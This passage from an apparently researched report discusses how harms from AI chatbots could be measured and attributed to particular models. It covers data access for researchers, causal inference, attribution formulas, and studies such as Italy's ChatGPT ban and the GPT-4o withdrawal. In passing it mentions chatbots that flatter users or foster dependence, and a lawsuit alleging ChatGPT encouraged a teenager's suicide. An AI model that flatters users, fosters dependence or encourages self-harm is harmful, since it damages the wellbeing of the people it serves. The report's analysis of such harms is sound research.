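Slow, widespread harm falls largely outside all these rules. A chatbot that makes a million people slightly more dependent on it causes no single event for a developer to report. Sharma and colleagues found potential for this kind of harm by analysing a large sample of conversations, and outsiders would need similar access to conversations to do the same.

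### Opening the data to outsiders

Strauss and colleagues propose structured access to the telemetry of deployed systems (logs, traces and business metrics). They argue that independent researchers are limited to incomplete incident databases, old or heavily aggregated chat data, and tests of public models. In partnerships between companies and universities, the company typically restricts access and requires its approval before publication. The proposal has become technically easier to implement because widely used monitoring software such as LangSmith and OpenTelemetry already records telemetry in structured forms that an outside researcher could query.

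A tiered version of the proposal would let fewer people see the more sensitive data. For instance, the public might see the number of weekly users of each model by country and age group. Vetted researchers might also see summaries of groups of conversations, like those that Anthropic's Clio produces. A few of them could read individual conversations inside a secure facility, but not take copies.

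Privacy is the most serious objection to the last tier. Someone who told a chatbot about a suicide attempt did not agree to let a professor read the conversation, even with her name removed. Summaries carry less risk but, as with Clio, they can hide rare cases. User counts in broad categories carry almost no privacy risk, and analysts need them to turn reports into rates or to apply the method of Dai and colleagues. For open-weight models, though, perhaps nobody knows the count.

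Companies also worry about liability. Strauss and colleagues think researchers will probably get access only if the law includes safe harbours, which protect those who share data from some legal consequences. A badly drafted safe harbour could shield a company from claims by people it has harmed. A narrower one would stop plaintiffs from treating the act of sharing as an admission but still let them obtain the same logs through a court. That might be too little protection for companies to volunteer much data, in which case access would have to be compulsory.

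The trade-secret objection is stronger for detailed traces, which can reveal system prompts, a product's design and its business customers, than for total user numbers. OpenAI itself announces that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users. Competitors would learn more from user numbers for each model version, but a regulator could publish these as ranges or after a few months' delay.

The EU's Digital Services Act already allows vetted researchers to request data from very large search engines and platforms, including social media sites, to study systemic risks. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose another way of providing suitable data. A similar rule could work for chatbots, though their conversations are on average far more private than public posts.

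Signatories to the code of practice under the EU AI Act promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards, with some exceptions. This access helps evaluators test a model but doesn't show them how people use it, so it mostly adds to pre-deployment evaluation.

Information about a model's past can matter even for testing. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed.

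In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to slow the development of AI and gain time to manage its risks. The news agency ANI reported that the first was to place evaluators from outside organisations within AI companies, that Anthropic committed to this, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could avoid some objections to sharing data. They could read logs on the company's own machines under a confidentiality agreement, so no conversations or trade secrets would have to leave the company. They could also see unreleased models, unlike researchers with access only to product telemetry.

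Outside evaluators have already found important incidents, but they can also contribute to them. In its account of third-party cyber evaluations involving its models, OpenAI credits the UK's AI Security Institute with identifying and investigating activity by the models. It also says that Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, notified it of an incident in July 2026. Irregular's exercise was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and a made-up target shared its name with a real website.

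The value of embedded evaluators will depend on terms that a pledge doesn't settle. If the company chooses them, pays them and can veto what they publish, they will have much the same difficulty as the academic partners Strauss and colleagues describe. A confidentiality agreement could protect users' conversations and trade secrets while allowing evaluators to report incidents to a regulator and publish rates of harm.

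Evaluators would also need enough computing power to search the records. OpenAI's review of its past incidents covers around 50 petabytes of data and uses about 7,000 dedicated chips. Without some of that computing power, an evaluator at OpenAI in June would have had little chance of finding the Medicare breach among billions of runs, and would have had to rely on the company's own searches.

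## Why an aggregate effect is hard to trace to one model

An evaluator with access to all of a company's logs still couldn't see what users would have done without its model. Without this comparison, called the counterfactual, researchers can't establish how much of a change in society one model caused. Monitoring can still reveal a change across many users. Skumanich and Kim propose a framework for detecting such changes, and they state that it does not identify what caused them.

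### Four signals with other explanations

Skumanich and Kim suggest watching for four signals that appear only across many uses of a system. The last column of the table adds an innocent explanation for each.

| Signal | What it might indicate | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in the volume or speed of output | Automation or coordinated use | It is exam season |
| Repeated reuse of similar text or structure | People are copying a pattern that persuades or deceives | An employer has given its staff a template |
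| Personas that last across conversations | Coordinated or deceptive use | A company has given its customer-service chatbot a name and a character |
| Similar content in several places | A tactic is spreading between platforms | Everyone is responding to the same news story |

Skumanich and Kim acknowledge that increased use is not harmful in itself, that a lasting persona can be benign, and that none of the signals is definitive evidence of misuse.

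The monitoring system has five parts. The first collects data such as usage statistics wherever people or programs interact with the AI system, without storing the raw text. The second turns these data into signals over set periods, and the third compares the signals with a baseline to pick out unusual patterns. In the fourth, people who know the setting interpret the patterns and decide what to do. The fifth records what they saw and decided.

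In Skumanich and Kim's example of the writing assistant, such a system might alert a manager to similarities between the teams' documents. She might find that the assistant favours a particular structure, or that all the teams took the same writing course. To separate the two explanations, she would need similar teams that took the course but didn't have the assistant, and none of the framework's five parts provides that comparison group. Skumanich and Kim also report no test of the framework, so nobody knows how often it would raise false alarms or miss real problems.

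Because the framework doesn't track individuals, an analyst can't tell whether people changed after they began using the assistant or whether different people started using it. Skumanich and Kim suggest that the signals could show when AI is starting to displace human creativity, but that is a causal claim, and supporting it would require a comparison that their framework leaves out.

### What "the effect of a model" means

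The effect of a model is the average difference between people's outcomes with the model and their outcomes under a named alternative. If Y(m) is a person's outcome with model m, and Y(a) is the same person's outcome under alternative a, the effect is the average of

Y(m) − Y(a).

Nobody can observe the same person's outcomes both with and without a model over the same period, so researchers have to estimate at least one of them from other people or other times.

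How much of an aggregate effect can be attributed to one model depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and a year later 5,000 of them regret what they did. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Alternative | People with regrets under the alternative | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,000 | 1,000 more |
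| The previous version, which flattered people | 6,500 | 1,500 fewer |
| A rival model | 5,000 | None |

All three answers are correct. A journalist could write that the model led 1,000 people to regret their decision, while the company could claim that it spared 1,500 people that regret. Regulators deciding whether to allow such chatbots would need the first comparison, a company deciding whether to release an update would need the second, and a user choosing between two products would need the third.

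In *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, a proposal for assessing how AI affects well-being, Havrda and Rakova (2020) ask what would have happened if nobody had introduced the system. That question is still vague, because without a chatbot some people would have asked a friend, others would have used a search engine, and some would have asked nobody. The answer also depends on whether one person loses access or everyone does, since friends without chatbots may give different advice.

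Researchers also have to choose an outcome to measure. Rao and colleagues list this as a gap in the "large-scale impacts" section of their NIST report, because measures of how AI affects well-being are relatively new and little is known about how organisations could use them. One workshop participant pointed out that finance already has refined ways to find indicators of harm, while other sectors are still developing them. Rao and colleagues call in particular for measures of benefit. If researchers count only the users who regret leaving their jobs, they will miss those who are glad they left.

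### Heavy users who were already at risk

Even with a clear outcome and alternative, comparing heavy users of a model with everyone else can be badly misleading, because people choose how much to use it. Suppose 20 per cent of a million people are vulnerable, perhaps because they are depressed. Each year, 4 per cent of the vulnerable people have a mental health crisis, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The model doesn't change anyone's risk, but 20 per cent of the vulnerable people are heavy users, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

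| | Heavy users | Crises among them | Other people | Crises among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40,000 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 6,400 |
| Not vulnerable | 80,000 | 800 | 720,000 | 7,200 |
| Total | 120,000 | 2,400 | 880,000 | 13,600 |

Heavy users have a risk of 2 per cent and other people 1.55 per cent, so heavy users have 1.29 times the risk although the model does nothing. This ratio is the relative risk, RR. If p is the share of people who are heavy users, here 12 per cent, a formula that epidemiologists often use gives the share of all cases caused by heavy use as

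p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

The result is 3.4 per cent, or about 545 of the 16,000 crises. The correct number is zero.

Vulnerability is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both who uses the model and the outcome. The false effect disappears if the analyst compares heavy users with other people separately among the vulnerable and among everyone else, but she may not know who is vulnerable. If she excludes a random half of the vulnerable people, identified from her records, heavy users among the remaining people still have 1.23 times the risk of the others, so this partial information removes only a small part of the error. Heavy use can also be a symptom, since someone who is getting worse may stay up all night talking to a chatbot.

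The formula, which the epidemiologist Morton Levin introduced for smoking and lung cancer, can give a wrong estimate even with a corrected relative risk. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) show why in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*. Suppose heavy use raises everyone's risk by half. Heavy users then have 3,600 crises instead of 2,400, so the model causes 1,200 of the new total of 17,200, or 7.0 per cent. With the uncorrected relative risk of 1.94, Levin's formula gives 10.1 per cent. With the correct relative risk of 1.5, it gives 5.7 per cent, because it treats heavy users as if they had the same underlying risk as the whole population.

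A different formula, by the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, avoids this by using the share of heavy users among people who had a crisis, here 20.9 per cent. Multiplying that share by (RR − 1)/RR gives the correct 7.0 per cent. The formula works if the relative risk is the same for vulnerable people and everyone else. Ferguson and colleagues note that researchers often use Levin's formula anyway because its inputs are easier to find in published work. The same would probably be true for AI, since it is much easier to survey how many people use chatbots than to find out how many people in crisis do.

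### Non-users and rival models

Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection, but a model can also affect people who don't use it. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, the employer interviews ten, and a random half of the applicants use an AI assistant. If the users get eight of the interviews, their success rate is 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the others. The assistant seems to raise an applicant's chances by 12 percentage points, but the employer would have interviewed ten people anyway, so the average effect on getting an interview across all 100 applicants is zero.

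Other effects fall on users and non-users alike. Skumanich and Kim cite a ProPublica report that staff at the US Department of Transportation were being directed to use Google's Gemini to draft safety regulations. A badly drafted rule could endanger passengers who have never used a chatbot. Comparing passengers who use Gemini with those who don't would not reveal this harm, because both groups travel under the same rules.

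Researchers can try to capture aggregate effects by comparing whole groups. Havrda and Rakova suggest, for example, introducing a system in only one of two similar regions. The comparison would include effects on neighbours and competitors, but with only two regions, a factory closure in one could explain the difference. Text written with AI in one region would also reach readers in the other.

Many people use more than one model, which blurs comparisons further. Suppose models A and B each raise the share of people who regret a decision from 4 to 5 per cent. Researchers withhold A from a random half of its users, and 60 per cent of that half switch to B while the rest use no AI. The share with regrets in this group will be 4.6 per cent, so A will appear to add 0.4 percentage points instead of one. That is the correct estimate of A's effect if A alone disappeared, but it understates how much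 either model affects people compared with no AI.

A company's logs don't show what its users do with rival products. Even with complete records, researchers would need to consider every combination of models a person might use. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, a paper on disease, defines a separate possible outcome for each combination of risk factors. With ten models that a person either uses or doesn't, there are 1,024 combinations, and most would probably contain too few people to study.

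### Models that change, act slowly or spread out of sight

A chatbot may get a new model, a new system prompt and a memory feature within a few months, whereas researchers studying a drug can assume that the pills stay the same during a trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) notes that running a new randomised trial for every proposed update is typically infeasible. The paper instead tries to bound a new model's effect using an old trial. It checks whether the new model would have made the right prediction for each person in that trial, and assumes that right predictions lead to outcomes at least as good as wrong ones do.

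This could work for a model that predicts which patients will get worse, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because advice about a marriage, for example, has no correct answer to check. Trust complicates even the medical case. The paper describes an earlier argument that doctors will pay less attention to a model that flags every patient as high-risk than to a more precise one, even for patients both models flag.

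Companies usually run randomised comparisons of versions for only weeks, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the effects of AI agents may be delayed and diffuse. If a company replaces its model every four months and an effect takes a year to appear, a user will have used three versions by then. Someone might come to depend on the first version and suffer the consequences while using the third. An analyst comparing outcomes before and after the latest release would blame the wrong version, or perhaps a recession that began the same month.

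Researchers may not know how many people use an open-weight model. To calculate the share of cases the model causes, they need the share of users among the cases (for Miettinen's formula) or in the population (for Levin's). Suppose a model raises its users' risk by half and there is no confounding. The model causes 1.0 per cent of cases if 2 per cent of the population use it, and 4.8 per cent if 10 per cent do. Download figures don't show how many people use a model, because one copy may serve a million people and another may never run.

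Rao and colleagues note that reviewing how others use open-weight models takes continuing resources. Copies of a model also differ, because people retrain them for their own purposes. If researchers found that a modified copy had caused harm, they would have to decide whether to count that harm as an effect of the original model. A comparison group can also include people who unknowingly use a copy through an app that doesn't name its model.

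### When two models share the cause

In the cases so far, each model has had a definite effect, even if nobody could measure it. But when several models contribute to the same outcome, their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose ten people stop taking a necessary medicine after consulting both model A and model B. Either model's advice alone might have been enough to make them stop, or they might have stopped only because the two models agreed.

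| | Either model would have been enough | Both models were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases prevented by removing only A | 0 | 10 |
| Cases prevented by removing only B | 0 | 10 |
| Cases prevented by removing both | 10 | 10 |
| A's share by Shapley value | 5 | 5 |
| A's share by market share, if A has 80% of the market | 8 | 8 |

If either model alone would have caused all ten cases, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own product would have changed nothing. If both models were needed, withdrawing either one would have prevented all ten cases, so adding the two effects gives 20 cases when there were only ten.

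Totals above 100 per cent occur in real health statistics. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite global estimates that attribute 39.1 per cent of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking and 31.8 per cent to alcohol. With three other risk factors, the total is 115.8 per cent. The individual percentages can still be correct, because removing either of two joint causes can prevent the same death.

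Lee and Wu therefore assign a separate share to the combined action of several causes. For deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, they attribute 19.7 per cent to smoking alone, 18.5 per cent to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1 per cent to the two together, and the rest to other causes. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6 per cent of the deaths, because it would also prevent those attributed to the two together.

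This method would be difficult to apply to AI. It requires seven numbers for two causes and 2,047 for ten. It also assumes that two sufficient causes never complete at the same moment, which excludes cases where either of two models would have been enough to produce the effect. Lee and Wu also do not settle how to divide the 27.1 per cent among joint causes.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the joint part. The analyst imagines removing the models in every possible order, notes how many cases each removal prevents, and takes the average for each model. In the first column of the table, removing A first prevents no cases and removing it second prevents ten, so its share is five. In the second column these numbers are reversed, so its share is again five. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large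 scale surveys*, applied the same kind of averaging to risk factors for cardiovascular disease.

Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they are attractive for dividing a bill. But A's share is five in both columns, although withdrawing A would prevent no cases in one and all ten in the other. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product therefore needs the first three rows of the table. Shapley shares are also only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* divided an estimated effect on the liver among five conditions, including high blood pressure, and none of the shares differed significantly from zero.

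Market-share liability divides responsibility among companies without estimating how much harm each one's product caused. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered the case of women whose mothers had taken the hormone drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the women often couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share, unless the company could prove it hadn't made the pills in question.

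This rule suits AI models poorly because they behave differently from one another. If model A has 80 per cent of the market but rarely gives dangerous advice, its developer would still pay for most of the harm model B causes. Many users can also show from their chat history which model they used. The rule makes more sense for harm from text of unknown origin, such as large numbers of fake reviews, but even then somebody would have to estimate the market share of open-weight models.

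### One person's case

A court usually has to decide whether a product harmed a particular person, not how much harm it does on average. *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the difference with public attention to an event, which fades on its own and may fade faster after an announcement. Comparing many events can show the average effect of such announcements. To find the effect of one announcement, researchers first have to estimate how quickly attention would have faded without it.

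In the earlier example, heavy use raises the risk of a crisis by half, so 1,200 of the 3,600 heavy users who have a crisis would not have had one otherwise, but the statistics don't identify them. With a relative risk (RR) of 1.5, the chance that the model caused a given heavy user's crisis is (RR − 1)/RR, or one in three, if the model never protects anyone. Civil courts commonly ask whether causation is more likely than not, so on these figures alone every claimant would lose. If the relative risk were 3, the chance would be two in three and every claimant would win, including the one in three whom the model had not harmed.

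An average can hide harm completely. If a chatbot prevents 100 suicides in a year and causes 100 others, its average effect on deaths is zero. A perfect randomised trial could find no difference even if the chatbot caused the death at issue in a lawsuit.

Courts can look at evidence about the individual. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The conversations in such a case can show what the chatbot said, how the person responded and which of them mentioned suicide first. They are much better evidence about one person than a relative risk is, but they don't directly show what that person would have done without the chatbot.

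The law also doesn't always require proof that the harm would not have happened otherwise. If two fires merge and either alone would have burned down a house, American courts often hold the person who started each fire responsible. Similar reasoning could prevent two AI companies from escaping liability by each arguing that the other's model would have caused the harm anyway.

Researchers are trying to automate judgements about what caused a particular event. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) warns that people could misuse such methods to assign blame mechanically, and that the results are only as reliable as the specified causal model. For a suicide, that model would have to include the person's illness, family and friends, and the two sides in a lawsuit would probably disagree about all of them.

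### Tracing a decision to a step or a training stage

Another kind of attribution traces an outcome to steps within the AI system. If a lender's agent refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know which of the agent's steps led to the refusal. Researchers can rerun the agent with one step changed, which they can't do with a person's life, but the answer still depends on how they define an effect.

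*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves information, the last step acts on it, and the other two have no influence on the outcome. The last step follows the retrieved information 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws that step's output at random and reruns the later steps.

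If the later steps get fresh randomness, the useless first step appears to have the same effect as the retrieval, because rerunning the chain from the first step also changes what the agent retrieves. If the later steps keep their original randomness, the useless steps correctly show no effect, but the retrieval also shows no effect in about one run in ten, when its direct influence and its influence through the last step cancel out. A measured effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

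Mahale also compared this second measure with an existing rule that selects the latest step with a clear effect. The two selected different steps in 52 of 60 runs. The rule selected the last step, after which the outcome was fixed, while Mahale's measure selected the retrieval, which had made the difference. Both answers are defensible, so anyone who reports the cause of an agent's decision needs to state which definition they used. Mahale has not yet tested the method on a real system, where even replaying a decision can be difficult. In one experiment the paper cites, a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at its least random setting.

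This matters under the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has given people adversely affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the EU has postponed several duties to December 2027, including the duty to design such systems to keep logs. Until then, a lender may have no record from which anyone could reconstruct each step of a decision, though Mahale doesn't claim that the law requires an explanation of each step.

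Developers may also want to know which part of training produced a behaviour. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a training stage as the difference between the finished model and the model that would have resulted if the developer had skipped only that stage's updates. Retraining a large model to measure this would be expensive, so they estimate how each update's effect carries through later updates. They used this method to identify stages in which image classifiers and toxic-text detectors had learned misleading shortcuts.

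Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a whole training stage by adding up the estimated effects of its updates. This approximation could be wrong when two updates matter only in combination, much as the percentages for smoking and alcohol don't simply add up. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the model. A developer could learn that fine-tuning had made a chatbot flatter people and still not know whether anyone had left a job because of the flattery.

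## What studies of real use have been able to attribute

To learn whether a chatbot's flattery affects people's lives, researchers have to study people as well as models. The most reliable method is again random assignment. The main trials of chatbots and well-being have involved at most a few thousand people for about a month. Studies of whole countries or labour markets cover far more people, but make it harder to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

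### Trials of chatbots and well-being

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial run for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which employed four of the paper's eleven authors. For four weeks, 981 people talked to GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

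The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small effects. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports in its abstract that no significant effects of the assigned conditions were detected. With about 109 people in each group, that result doesn't rule out modest effects.

All nine groups used GPT-4o, so the trial couldn't compare it with another model or with no chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were lonelier, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chosen to chat more.

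Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing model versions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, while it ran, to create five variants that were more or less "relationship-seeking", from cold and formal to very warm. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and shows interest in a friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the variants, and participants talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

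On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Even so, they felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm variants ended, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. An A/B test that collected ratings for only a day or two would have missed that the difference in engagement shrank over time.

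Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm variant instead of a cold one. After a month, however, people given warm and cold variants had equally good emotional health, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations.

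Because assignment was random, Kirk and colleagues can attribute these differences to the model's warmth. Comparing two released versions would usually allow a less specific attribution, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. But no company had released the variants used in the trial. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model from 2025 was mildly relationship-seeking by their measure, which relied on GPT-4.1 to score test replies. Applying the trial's results to ChatGPT or Claude therefore takes some guesswork.

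Participants could also use other chatbots, and a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. This would make the groups more alike and might hide an effect on well-being. The trial's evidence about using AI at all is weaker than its evidence about warmth, because it comes from comparing the participants with 1,506 people in a separate study who had just one conversation. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies. In that comparison, a month of emotional conversations made no difference to emotional health, while people who discussed politics ended up slightly better off.

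Two smaller trials did randomly assign some people to do something other than chat with an AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with other people, but the researchers hadn't randomized how human it seemed. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

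In 2026 a trial at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person were less lonely after two weeks, and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal. If the groups were equal in size, the standard formula gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two of them, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm from the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' trial was more sensitive, since its margin of error of 0.05 implies an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 between warm and cold variants.

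These results differ from survey findings. 404 Media describes a study from the same laboratory that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. The trials make it more plausible that loneliness causes some of the chatbot use, though they lasted only a few weeks, which may be too short for a chatbot to make someone lonely.

The trials are also far too small to study crises. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be only one or two of the 2,028 people in the largest trial.

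### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, while people in neighbouring countries kept their access. This created a comparison that researchers couldn't have arranged themselves. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used it to study the daily coding output of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries.

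Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

For example, if Italian output fell from 100 to 94 while output elsewhere rose from 100 to 102, the estimate would be −6 − 2 = −8. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as a shared public holiday. The method fails if something else affected Italian programmers differently from the others in the same days.

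Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Novices may have been losing time on faulty suggestions, but output data can't show why they improved. The study replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which had reported a short-lived fall in output. Such a large change in the main finding is a reason for caution about both versions.

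The earlier version also found that people bypassed the block. If a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT and half of those kept their access, only one in eight would have lost it, and an 8 per cent fall in those programmers' output would appear as a 1 per cent fall across the group. The ban also removed every model in ChatGPT at once, so any effect can be attributed only to the product as a whole. It is weak evidence of what would happen today, when many more people use chatbots and have several to choose from.

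Service outages could provide a similar comparison, since companies publish the times when their services fail. An outage of a few hours might reveal a fall in the amount of code written or customer-service replies sent, but it would be too short for studying loneliness or lost skills. Outages may also be more likely when demand is high, in which case researchers would have to separate the effect of losing the chatbot from the effect of a busy period. People can also switch to a rival chatbot within minutes.

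### The arrival and withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. This looks like an ideal test of a single version's effects, because only the model changed. Many users objected under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI later announced that API access to GPT-4o would end in February 2026.

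*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the replacement of GPT-4o as a natural experiment and compares reactions across cultures in the first 48 hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses what users wrote about it. One person was "in full grief mode", and another said their companion, Rui, couldn't exist on any other model. These users were attached to a particular version, and a general dislike of change doesn't fully explain what they wrote. But people who post about their grief are a small and unusual group, and neither study measured whether users became lonelier, slept worse or recovered within a week.

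*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no published study had measured the claims behind #keep4o. It fills part of that gap by assessing the psychological safety of different GPT models. Such tests can show how the models differ, but not how the change of model affected users.

Italian programmers could be compared with French ones, but GPT-4o disappeared for most ChatGPT users at about the same time. When the model temporarily returned for paying users only, a researcher could have compared changes in their well-being with changes among free users. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, which would need OpenAI's records or a survey that was already running. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts and a period in which both models are available, to make the change easier for users. If a company chose at random which users switched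 first, a gradual rollout would also give researchers a comparison group.

The nearest thing to evidence about a single version in everyday use comes from GPT-4o's release in May 2024. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks themes in posts on the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about therapy and emotional attachment appeared as early as March 2023 but became much more common after GPT-4o's release. Personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact also increased then. Poetic language and talk of AI sentience changed later, around the release of Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July 2024, so a new feature may have mattered as much as a new model.

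The timing fits an effect of GPT-4o, but the forum's membership may also have changed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a report by the analytics company Appfigures that the release brought ChatGPT's mobile app its biggest jump in revenue up to then. If new members were more interested in companionship than existing ones, the posts would have changed even if the model had no effect on existing users. The data also include only 2,926 posts about companionship and 2,253 about therapy over three years, all from people who chose to write about these uses in public.

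### Questions on Stack Overflow and Reddit

Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT's release. The obvious explanation is that people now ask a chatbot instead. Researchers can test this by comparing Stack Overflow with forums that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, such as those on subjects it handled badly, or programming forums in China and Russia, where people couldn't officially use it. If activity fell further on Stack Overflow than on these forums, and all of them had followed the same trend before the release, ChatGPT becomes a more likely cause.

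The Stack Overflow comparison is weaker than Italy's because no authority switched access on or off for only one group. Stack Overflow also had other problems, and its activity was already declining before ChatGPT. Programmers had other AI tools too, so even with a well-matched comparison, researchers could attribute the extra fall only to the arrival of AI assistants or, at most, to ChatGPT as a product. A fall in questions isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot saves time, although the next person can't find that answer on a public page.

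*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the pattern isn't universal. The study compared communities where people ask for information with control communities, up to six months after the launch. Posting in the informational communities did not fall relative to the controls. The estimated increase was about 4 to 7 per cent whichever single community was left out. Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, produced estimates of similar size, so the result is consistent with no change.

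Six months was early, when few people used ChatGPT compared with later, but a longer period would bring in other causes. By 2024 and 2025, Google was summarising answers on its results page, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit, and showing Reddit threads more prominently, which sent people there. Researchers can't separate these changes from the effect of ChatGPT by counting posts. Some posts may also come from machines. In the later period, the share of machine-like posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the controls. The fall on Stack Overflow may therefore be mostly specific to programming or to the site itself, and it doesn't show that chatbots have replaced online questions in general.

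### Young workers' jobs

The best-known dispute of this kind is about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up.

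Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs but were not dismissing more of them.

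Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that this is not an estimate of AI's causal effect. The table shows how a related figure changes when they allow for other differences between occupations. That figure compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, among firms observed since 2018. The last column is calculated from the published standard errors.

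| Allowing for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. If education is a proxy for other shocks to graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimates are better. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. The last row doesn't settle the matter, since its range includes both no effect and the full 18 points.

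In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is the more likely cause. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so firms have less reason to hire them. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do remotely, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. A study that includes only AI exposure could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for that of AI.

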